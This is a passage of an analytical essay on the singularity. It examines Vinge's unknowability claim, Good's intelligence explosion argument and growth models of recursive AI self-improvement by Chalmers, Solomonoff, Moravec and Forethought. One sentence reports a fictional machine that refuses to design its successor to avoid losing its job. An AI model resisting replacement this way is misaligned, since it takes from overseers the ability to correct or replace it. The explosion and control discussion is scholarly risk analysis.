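Others on the mailing list held that no forecast would be possible. In July 1998 Hanson asked whether his forecasts about the year 2098 would be no more accurate, on average, than forecasts an ancestor might have made in 1898. Eugene Leitl replied "Essentially, yes" (quoted in Clemmensen 1998). Leitl thought that if the singularity had happened by 2098, a forecaster could safely rule out only what breaks the laws of physics. He allowed that Hanson's forecasts might turn out to be accurate, but said nobody could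 tell beforehand.

Clemmensen wanted to grant Hanson a little more than that, yet three days later he was defending the very strong claim that no one can assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of a way to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, although other people can, so one person's failure to find a method does not show that there isn't one.

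The barrier might also depend on the observer. Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon moves with the observer. Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, concluded that the singularity is always in the future and will never be reached. In his view, people whose own intelligence rises on the way will see further and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made much the same objection when he met Vinge at a conference in 1982. Vinge recalled to Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said, and he expected to find the journey quite clear.

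In September 1998 Vinge conceded that "horizon" would be the more accurate word for what a person who became greater than human would see. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human than like past technological horizons. People had coped with those because the human mind is flexible. Someone who has never seen a telephone, for example, can learn to use one in an afternoon.

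Vinge also doubted that someone who crossed the horizon would still be the same person. A four-cell embryo changes so much as it grows into a child that he found it strange to say the embryo had crossed a horizon, even though one could describe the child as an enhanced embryo.

By 2008 Vinge accepted that unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. But it would be moot only for those people, because what an enhanced person could understand in 2040 doesn't help an unenhanced forecaster today.

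### The argument from the goldfish

Vinge's reasons are scattered through interviews and essays, but they fit together into an argument. The central one appears in his 2001 interview with *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction excerpts. After human-equivalent machines arrive, he said, the "creative impetus would not be from us", and so the future would be "in some sense unknowable". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

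1. Technology will produce minds greater than human.
2. Those minds, and no longer people, will originate most new ideas and inventions.
3. People can foresee what a mind will originate only if they can follow its thinking.
4. People cannot follow the thinking of a mind far above their own.
5. Therefore people cannot foresee what will happen once such minds exist.

The comparison with goldfish supports the fourth step. Vinge told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing in their interview. More facts or more time would not help the fish, because its mind could not use them. If people are to a superhuman mind as goldfish are to people, then more research on the future won't help people either.

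This requires a mind that is better than a human one, not just a faster one. In his 1993 essay, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity" for something more profound that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". By the same reasoning, if engineers only sped up human minds, ordinary people might struggle to keep up with them but could still read and understand what they wrote. The goldfish comparison therefore applies only if strong superhumanity is possible.

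The third step is open to doubt whether or not the goldfish analogy holds. A beginner who can't follow a chess master's thinking can still predict that the master will win, and Bostrom argued that people could predict some outcomes from a superintelligence's goals.

### Hanson on language, Finney on insects

Hanson rejected the fourth step. As Vinge summarised his view, a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and the size of the gap doesn't much matter. Humans have already crossed the important threshold, because they have a language that can express almost any claim and can carry out any computation given enough time and paper.

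Damien Sullivan, to whom Hanson was replying in *Incomprehensible Minds*, had made a related point. Under the Church–Turing thesis, a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure that anything can. Sullivan noticed that people use the thesis to argue that machines can think, and then assume that the resulting machine will do something the thesis rules out. If a superintelligence is a program, a person could in principle work through it by hand.

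The Church–Turing thesis implies that a person could in principle work through any program, but a forecaster needs an answer before the event. If a machine performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and a person performs one, the person would need 10¹⁸ seconds to work through one second of the machine's activity. That is about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Someone who checks every step of a long calculation may also have no idea what it is for.

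Hanson's better reply draws on the sciences of mind and doesn't require following a superhuman mind's every thought. Researchers in artificial intelligence, neuroscience and philosophy have developed concepts for sorting the minds of people, animals and machines. Hanson thought these concepts were rich enough for us to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", work out the strengths and weaknesses of each, and ask when someone would be able to build it and would want to.

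Hanson also said that Vinge would have to show that the world will start producing minds people can't now imagine before it has built many of the minds they can, and that the unimaginable minds will be the ones that matter. Neither man had evidence on this point. Hanson could show how much existing concepts cover, but nobody can list the concepts that people lack. He admitted that he had been seduced by the "apparent generality" of human language and computation.

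Finney (1998), a programmer on the same list, was willing to suppose that posthumans would stand to people as people stand to insects, but he objected that the comparison is badly framed. Insects probably don't understand anything, so we learn nothing special about the gap between insects and humans from their failure to understand us. A fair comparison should start from something insects can do. Their instincts embody a working model of the world, which a butterfly uses to find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney therefore asked whether an insect's model predicts human behaviour in the model's own terms.

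Simple predictions about more intelligent beings often succeed. Butterflies flee from large animals, which correctly anticipates that some people will try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding anything about them. Finney concluded that people might likewise draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans whose mental lives were far beyond their imagination.

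Finney's argument shows that forecasting does not require understanding, but it is less reassuring than he suggested. Natural selection adapted insects' instincts to large animals over millions of years, whereas people have had no superhuman mind to learn from. His examples are also mostly survivors. An insect species that died out when farmers drained its marsh had no instinct that predicted the drainage, which was the human behaviour that mattered most to it.

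### What Vinge conceded

Vinge remarked that in the past people had mostly doubted that anyone could make an artificial mind equal to a human one. The commentators in 1998 more often doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and he answered by splitting his claim. The mild form, which he thought "still very credible", was that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. He had some points that gave him an intuition against Hanson's view that human-level minds can understand higher ones, but he admitted that he did not have "any killer argument".

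He apologised because several of those points rested on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly on analogies with distributed computer systems. The problem is bigger than his apology suggests, because if nobody can know anything about superhuman minds, nobody can know that they will resemble distributed systems, and the argument loses its support. The mild form avoids this problem because it allows people to know something about such minds.

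Vinge's intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He described a creature whose self-aware part might be no deeper than a person, but which had "extraordinarily good 'intuition'" because it coordinated vast amounts of information below the level of consciousness. He called this "fairly imaginable". People already work this way on a smaller scale, since they are unaware of most of what their brains do.

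Vinge attached a 1996 essay to his replies, offering it as one "possible flavor of unknowability". It describes a worldwide network of billions of computing nodes, many of them superhuman. Large minds form to work on a hard problem and then break up into smaller minds. Vinge modeled this on bacteria, which exchange genes across species, and on companies, which merge and divide without losing their knowledge. He found such a world frightening because it would undermine the idea of a lasting self.

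The essay is easy to follow, so it is an odd example of the unknowable. But a forecaster's questions about how many individuals would live in that world, or how long each would live, would have no clear answers. The concepts used in the questions would no longer fit, even though the facts would not be hidden. This is probably the best way to give the mild claim definite content.

Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that speculating would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". He thought they mainly disagreed about timing. Many people would accept that their descendants might become unimaginable in a billion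 years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

Nine days later Hanson gave up on the debate in a post that begins "O.K. Uncle", complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is fair to Vinge's two statements as worded, since neither names a forecasting method that would fail. The 1996 essay does better because it gives a reason why counting individuals would stop working.

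### A prediction horizon without superintelligence

Forecasting might also fail because a fast-changing system is unstable, even if no mind in it is greater than human. Sandberg describes such a model by Hamacher, who thought the growth equations of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil left out competition, coordination and resource allocation. Hamacher used a cobweb model, in which producers respond to prices with a delay.

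Suppose that farmers bring a quantity q of grain to market. Demand, D, determines the price p that buyers will pay for it. The farmers then look at that price and decide how much to grow next, according to their supply curve, S:

p(t+1) = D(q(t))

q(t+1) = S⁻¹(p(t+1))

S⁻¹, the inverse of the supply curve, gives the quantity that farmers will offer at a given price. A big harvest lowers the price, so farmers plant less. The smaller harvest then raises the price, and they plant more. Depending on the shapes of the two curves, the market may settle down, swing between the same values forever, or become chaotic. In the chaotic case the quantities never repeat, and two markets that start almost alike soon look quite different.

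The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they separate. When λ is positive, a small error ε₀ in the forecaster's knowledge of the present grows roughly as ε₀ exp(λt). If the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate is ε, the forecast is useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(ε/ε₀)

Suppose errors double with every harvest, so that λ is about 0.69. A forecaster who knows the present quantity to within 0.1 per cent, and can tolerate an error of 10 per cent, can predict about 6.6 harvests ahead. Measuring the present quantity ten times more precisely extends this only to about 10 harvests. If producers responded every month instead of every year, 6.6 rounds would last less than seven months. Hamacher adjusted the model to imitate new products replacing old ones, and found that a prediction horizon became more likely.

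This barrier differs from Vinge's in most respects. It is not tied to a particular event, and like the limit of a weather forecast, it stays the same distance ahead as time passes. It rules out only detailed predictions, because someone who knows both curves understands the market completely and can often say what range prices will stay in. It would also limit a superhuman forecaster, since better measurements would extend the forecast by only a few rounds.

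Sandberg nevertheless defines the prediction horizon as the result of either cause, "rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence", and lists Vinge as its proponent. Vinge himself separated the two when he told Orban that progress would probably never become too fast for people to understand unless something smarter than humans appeared. Hamacher's model doesn't refute this, since a market can be impossible to forecast even when everybody understands it, but it doesn't support it either, because the instability would exist with or without superhuman minds.

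### What the mild and strong versions commit a holder to

The mild version is close to Yudkowsky's core version of the claim. Anyone who holds it must believe that superhuman minds will drive progress and that some current forecasting methods will fail as a result, and they should explain which methods and why. They can still make forecasts, attach probabilities to them and turn out to be wrong. They need not say how quickly the change will come or what the new world will be like. Vinge insisted that his two statements did not restrict the form that world could take.

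The mild version would also prove false if superhuman machines plainly ran research and industry without making progress any harder to understand. For example, people might follow explanations of the latest inventions as easily as their great-grandparents followed explanations of electric light, and economists' models might work as well as they ever did.

Anyone who holds the strong version must believe that, apart from the laws of physics, nothing people know today makes any outcome after superhuman intelligence more likely than another. This leaves no basis for either hope or fear. They can list human extinction among the possibilities, as Vinge did in 1993, but cannot call it likely or unlikely. They also have no grounds for thinking that one way of creating the first superhuman mind would be safer than another.

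Vinge made such judgements. In 1993 he wrote that people could set the initial conditions in ways "less inimical than others", and in 1998 he called a slow transition "ever so much safer" than a fast one. Both are rough forecasts about life after superhuman minds exist, so they are consistent only with the mild version of his claim.

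## Good's claim: machines that design better machines cause an intelligence explosion

Vinge took from Good the idea that superhuman minds would soon create still greater ones. Good's 1965 paper is mostly about how brains store memories and meanings. He made the case for this idea in one paragraph, so later writers have had to work out what the argument assumes.

### The argument of 1965

Good's paragraph contains roughly these steps:

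1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
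6. Therefore people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The proviso applies only to the sixth step. A machine that ignored its makers could also set off the explosion, but its makers might then urgently need another invention. Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative. Good had already written in 1959 that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

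Good did not explain why the improvements in step 4 would continue, but Chalmers gives a reason. People built the first such machine, so it is no better than the best machine that people can build. If it is a better designer than people are, it can build a machine better than any they can build, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

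A machine might also be able to design a better one and not do it. Good discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. His answer covers a machine that fears replacement, but not one that has no interest in improvement.

Good's "explosion" was more modest than the word suggests. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He expected medicine, for example, to make giant strides every month. A burst of discovery that lasted ten years and then ended would fit this definition.

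Good also took seriously the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling. He thought it probably does not, but that if it does, the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred human geniuses. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would face insuperable organisational problems, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. An editor of the volume added that some problems, such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

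### From human level to far above it

Good's argument begins with a machine far above human level, so it needs a further argument that people can build one. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He had earlier suggested that matching a small lizard was the hard part. He thought that getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, but that getting from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. He gave no evidence for these ratios.

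Chalmers distinguishes three stages. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the most intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. He argues that people will build AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+.

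All three premises include the condition that nothing gets in the way. Chalmers calls the possible obstacles "defeaters", such as disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of interest. He does not count everything that could prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion trivial. A nuclear war that stopped research would be a defeater, but if machines were unable to design better machines, his premise would be false.

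To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This premise therefore depends on how people first build AI, which Good's paragraph doesn't discuss.

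Chalmers also notes that the loop need not start at human level, because a less intelligent system might be able to improve itself. In 1959 Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so he expected a short transition from having no very good machines to having a great many. He hoped that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

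### How much better is each new machine?

Chalmers says the most important assumption in the step from AI+ to AI++ is one he calls the proportionality thesis: a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If that continues, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that started the series.

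Suppose instead that the gains halve, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, and the series never ends. But the gains multiply to 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which approaches 1.21, so no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Good's first four steps can therefore be true while the fifth is false.

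In his strong version, Yudkowsky rules out such dwindling gains by requiring that each improvement trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If this average is k, the first improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … improvements, including itself. When k is 0.5, the total is 2. When k is 0.99, it is 100, so a loop can multiply human efforts a hundredfold without becoming a runaway. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

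These calculations assume that intelligence can be measured and multiplied. The choice of measure affects the result, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows only linearly. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any capacity that helps to create more of itself, such as programming ability. An explosion in programming ability would cause other abilities to explode only if they depend on it closely enough. He finds this more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

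### The growth exponent

The proportionality thesis leaves open how long each generation takes. Chalmers imagines machines that need two years of their own working time to design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The successor also needs two years of its own time, which is only one year in the outside world. The generations then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so infinitely many of them fit into four years. If the machines gained intelligence but no speed, 49 generations would take 98 years.

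Growth models bring time in through the equation that Sandberg uses to compare many kinds of growth:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is a capability, g sets the initial pace, and φ is the growth exponent, which determines how strongly present capability feeds its own growth. If X starts at 1 and φ is not 1, the solution is

X(t) = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]^(1/(1 − φ))

When φ is below 1, X keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. When φ is exactly 1, the solution is an ordinary exponential, exp(gt). When φ is above 1, the quantity in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/[g(φ − 1)], and X becomes infinite at that date.

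The table shows how much small changes in φ matter. In every row, capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| φ | X after 10 years | X after 50 years | X after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite from year 20 | – |

Each doubling of X takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get faster if φ is 1.5, with each taking about 0.71 times as long as the last, and slower if φ is 0.5, with each taking about 1.41 times as long.

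In research on intelligence, φ depends on two opposing effects. More capable machines do more research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Suppose that E is all the research effort so far and that capability grows as X = E^r. The number r then gives the returns to research: each doubling of total effort brings r doublings of capability. Once machines do the research, effort accumulates in proportion to their capability, so dE/dt = cX for some constant c. Therefore

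dX/dt = rE^(r − 1) × cX = rcX^(2 − 1/r)

and φ = 2 − 1/r. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above 1, is exponential if r is exactly 1, and is slower than exponential if r is below 1. The dispute over Good's claim is largely about the size of r and how long it would stay there.

Sandberg reports that some economists would allow only φ = 1. They ruled out higher values because, like Kurzweil, they rejected infinite knowledge, and they ruled out lower values because these imply that knowledge began from nothing at a definite date in the past. He replies that a simple model need not hold for all time.

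### Solomonoff's runaway

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff applied this kind of mathematics to research by machines in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). His model, as Sandberg sets it out, starts when machines can do research about as well as people. C is the effective size of the computer science community, machines included, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start, and they grow as follows:

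C′ = Rx

x′/x = AC

The dash means the rate of change per year. In the first equation, society spends a fixed amount R on machine researchers every year and gets more of them as computing becomes cheaper. In the second, a larger community improves computing faster. Solomonoff assumes that the original community would double x every four years, so A = ln(2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would double it in two years.

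Since x = C′/R, the second equation becomes x′ = (A/R)CC′. Integrating it from the start gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(C² − 1), and putting this into the first equation gives

C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

When C is large, the C² term dominates, so the growth exponent is effectively 2 and C reaches infinity in a finite time. The table gives that time for three levels of spending. With R = 1, the first year's spending would add about as many machine researchers as there are human ones, and with R = 0.01 it would add about 1 per cent as many. The last column assumes that doubling the community makes progress only 1.41 times as fast instead of twice as fast, as might happen, for instance, if people duplicate one another's work.

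| Spending, R | Years to infinity | Years to infinity with weaker returns to community size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 29.4 |

Sandberg gives slightly larger figures for Solomonoff's version (4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years). The runaway depends surprisingly little on money, since with a hundredth of the spending it takes less than five times as long. It also still happens with the weaker returns in the last column.

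The model is much more sensitive to Solomonoff's assumption that each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research as the one before. If each doubling instead takes twice as much research as the last, the second equation becomes x′/x = AC/x, or x′ = AC. Together with C′ = Rx, this gives ordinary exponential growth at a rate that approaches √(AR). With R = 1, computing power per dollar would double about every 1.7 years and never reach infinity. If the research needed per doubling grew even faster, growth would be slower than exponential.

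Solomonoff also assumes that money turns directly into researchers, that the machines never wear out, and that researchers need nothing except computing power. He measures time from the arrival of near-human machines, so the model gives no calendar date. It describes a single research community rather than the whole economy, though Sandberg thinks such rapid progress in computing would probably affect everyone else.

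### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

In the 1998 exchange on Vinge's idea, Hanson and the philosopher Max More both doubted that self-improvement would cause an intelligence explosion. Between them, they argued that improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones, and that even a very fast mind has to wait for the results of experiments.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that believers in rapid self-improvement rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported, and he finds the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom insufficient. One of his reasons for doubt is the first difficulty, that good ideas become harder to find.

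There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But returns to chip research were still high. Over those four decades, chip density doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That makes r, the number of density doublings per doubling of research effort, about 5, so each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more work than the last. By the reasoning in Solomonoff's model, a runaway fails only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the one before.

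However, chip research is a favorable case for Good's claim. The effort that Bloom and his colleagues measured includes spending on equipment, and a machine that thinks better doesn't automatically have more equipment. Research on intelligence may also have lower returns than research on chips. So the evidence does not settle whether r would stay above 1, but it does show that increasing difficulty alone is not enough to stop an explosion.

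Thorstad also disputes a stronger claim than Good's. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he defines a singularity hypothesis as a claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate, and that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. He considers the version in which self-improving machines quickly surpass the average person by orders of magnitude. Good's 1962 definition of an explosion does not require progress to keep accelerating, only to be far faster than science has ever been. Showing that acceleration soon ends would therefore refute the stronger claim but not Good's.

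In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tries to show that the returns are high enough for an explosion. He treats the explosion as a question about investment, asking how much ability a mind gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. His most distinctive evidence comes from human evolution. Brain size roughly tripled over about three million years, and he argues that natural selection would not have kept favoring bigger brains if the benefits had been falling off steeply. He also points out that human brains hardly changed over the course of economic history, so that history cannot show how fast research would go if each discovery also made the researchers more intelligent.

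The evolutionary argument shows that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the extra food they required and the more dangerous births they caused. It doesn't give a value for r, because natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not the ability to design brains. Our ancestors might also have crossed a single threshold, such as language, that later minds can't cross again. Hanson's view that human-level minds already have the most important general abilities supports this possibility. Yudkowsky himself calls the microeconomics of the explosion an open problem.

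### Three loops instead of one

Good wrote of machines designing machines, but modern AI systems depend on programs, chips and the factories that make the chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats these as separate feedback loops. It measures progress in effective compute, so halving the computing power a program needs for the same result counts as doubling the computing power available.

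| Loop | What machines take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and the equipment that makes them | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
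| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects machines to take over the loops in this order, because software work happens entirely on computers, while building factories needs capable robots. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at about 90 per cent for all three. These figures are its researchers' judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

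Estimates of the returns to software research are too uncertain to settle whether software alone would produce runaway growth. Forethought cites a central estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If these are values of r, the central estimate gives a growth exponent of about 1.17, and each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last. Each doubling takes 39 per cent less time at the top of the range, but 2.8 times as long at the bottom, where progress soon becomes very slow.

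The production loop is less uncertain because copying needs no new ideas. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones, so growth is exponential. If they also make any progress in robot design, growth becomes faster than exponential. Scarce materials would slow growth, though Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

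With several feedback loops, an explosion need not be continuous. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software improves a thousandfold very quickly and then stalls, and growth resumes later as machines take over chip research and factories. In its gradual scenario, the software and chip research loops are too weak to produce acceleration on their own, and the explosion begins slowly with the growth of industry. Good's argument covers these cases because it doesn't specify what the machines improve.

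The gains in the last column also look smaller when measured in generations of AI models. Forethought estimates that, if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, the whole software gain would equal about four jumps like those between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, or GPT-3 and GPT-4. Chip technology would add about two more jumps, and chip production between two and five.

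### Waiting for experiments

The need for experiments, a difficulty More and Hanson raise, would limit how quickly machines could design better machines. Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine for thinking and one for waiting while an experiment runs. If machines did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take a month, so research would go at most ten times faster. The same limit applies if people have to do a tenth of the work themselves.

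Defenders can answer that better researchers also waste fewer experiments, run more of them at once, and invent quicker ones. In software research, the experiments are run on computers. Forethought expects developers to start with the improvements with the shortest delays, then use the resulting machines to shorten the longer delays. All of this makes the limit less severe, but some delay will always remain.

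The remaining delay largely determines how fast the explosion can be. A 10¹²-fold gain takes about 40 doublings. If each doubling takes at least three months, roughly the recent doubling time of effective compute when Forethought wrote, the gain takes at least ten years. That would be a soft takeoff, a transition to superintelligence that takes years or decades. If doublings could take as little as a day, the gain could take less than six weeks, which would be a hard takeoff. Forethought considers a doubling time of about a day conceivable as a theoretical limit, partly because fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. But it notes that chips might take longer to make because, unlike a fly's brain, they can run many different programs.

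A minimum delay also prevents the infinities in the growth equations. Once every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential, even if φ would otherwise be above 1. So experiments can slow an explosion without stopping machines from becoming far more intelligent than people.

### A closed loop with sufficient returns

The self-improvement claim requires that machines be able to do nearly all the work of creating better machines, because any step that only people can do will eventually limit progress to the speed at which people can do it. It also requires that each improvement lead to enough further improvement that the combined gains take machines far above human level.

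Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind can be true even if the returns are too low for runaway growth. With a growth exponent of 0.5 and an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year, capability would increase a hundredfold in 180 years. That is too slow to be an explosion in Good's 1962 sense, but machines would still leave people far behind.

The claim would fail if machines took over AI research completely and their progress then levelled off near human ability. A slowdown while people still do essential parts of the research would be weaker evidence against it, because machines would not yet be designing better machines on their own.

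Good's argument doesn't imply a date, though he guessed at several. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take between about 13 and 30 years, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. He was wrong about how soon people could build the first machine, but that doesn't count against his claim about what such a machine would do.

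The claim also does not require intelligence to become infinite or society to change everywhere at once. Software could keep improving itself inside one company for some time while farms and hospitals carried on much as before. Good did expect wide effects, including overpopulation as disease disappeared and unemployment as robots took over the work, but those predictions needed further assumptions about how people would use the machines.

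The claim also implies nothing about how much people can foresee. Good thought ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he did predict how the machines would affect medicine and employment.

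## Acceleration and self-improvement: can a smooth curve contain a runaway?

People did the research behind every point on Kurzweil's curves. Good's claim is about what happens when machines take over that research, so anyone who agrees with both Kurzweil and Good has to say whether the curves would still apply afterwards. Yudkowsky thinks they would not, because progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

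The difference could be very large. In the 2005 chapter reproduced by The Kurzweil Library, Kurzweil says electronic circuits are several million times faster than neurons. Suppose that computing power doubles every year with human researchers, who are then replaced by equally able machines that think a million times faster. If research required only thinking, the next doubling would take about 32 seconds. Experiments and manufacturing would take too long to allow that, but even a hundredfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to less than four days. A forecast that assumed one doubling a year until 2099 would then be far too low.

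This argument is about speed, and it is compatible with a smooth curve. Yudkowsky compares the runaway to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission sets off, on average, more than one further fission. While the fuel lasts, the reaction grows exponentially. Suppose that each improvement in intelligence triggers 1.1 others. If a round of improvements takes a year, the number per round rises by 10 per cent a year. If a round takes a day, the number rises by 10 per cent a day, or by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a year. Both are straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky considers it a mistake to predict the fast rounds by extending the line drawn through the slow ones.

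### Kurzweil's faster scientists

Kurzweil thinks self-improvement is already part of the curve and is the reason it becomes so steep. In the chapter in The Kurzweil Library, he quotes Good's paragraph on the ultraintelligent machine, then asks what 1,000 scientists would accomplish if each were 1,000 times more intelligent than scientists today and worked 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them, and they would invent technology to make themselves even more intelligent. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's scientists, he writes, an hour would bring a century of progress in today's terms. Yet he insists that growth rates would stay finite, with "no discontinuity, no rupture".

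But his numbers are inconsistent. An hour at a million times normal speed is a million hours of work, or 114 years, so the century of progress comes entirely from speed and the extra intelligence adds nothing. Even so, a century of progress every hour is about 880,000 years of progress per year. Kurzweil's overall rate of progress, which doubles every decade, would be only 1,024 years per year in 2100 and would not reach 880,000 until the 2190s. He doesn't say when the million-fold scientists will arrive, but he expects machine intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100, so he can hardly mean that they will arrive nearly a century later.

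His steeper curve for computing doesn't close the gap either. Under the formula he fitted to 49 machines, computing per dollar would double about every eight months in 2045 and every four months in 2099. That is much faster than today, but very slow for researchers who do a century's work in an hour. If the fitted curve already includes self-improvement, its effect is mild.

### The correspondence of 1999

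It is partly a mathematical question whether a curve like Kurzweil's can include a feedback loop of this kind, and he discussed it with Moravec and Vinge in 1999. Vinge's 1993 essay had proposed that superhuman minds would create still greater ones at an increasing pace, but it gave no equations. Sandberg points out that one could model this as exponential growth in which new technology keeps shortening the doubling time. The exact equation determines whether growth then reaches infinity at a definite date or only gets faster.

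In February 1999 Moravec wrote a note called "Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity". According to Sandberg, he let X stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies the speed by the same factor:

V = e^X

If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, then dX/dt = 1 and V = e^t, which is Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, dX/dt = e^X, and knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Moravec then added the contributions of people and computers together:

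dX/dt = 1 + e^X

X = log[1/(e^(−t) − 1)]

Here t is negative before the singularity and zero when it arrives. The solution looks like Moore's Law for nearly all of its history. Suppose computers double in speed every two years when people work alone. Ten years before the singularity, the machines' contribution to knowledge is 3 per cent of the human one, and computers are 3 per cent faster than they would be under Moore's Law. Two years before it, the two contributions are equal and computers are twice as fast as they would be under Moore's Law. A forecaster could see the trend hold for decades and still have very little warning of the singularity.

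Moravec decided that the link between knowledge and speed in this model was far too optimistic, so he tried weaker links, and many of them still produced a singularity. The discussion with Vinge and Kurzweil turned to the equation dx/dt = x^φ, with the growth exponent φ between 1 and 2. Moravec was surprised to find that changing the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to make x infinite at a definite date.

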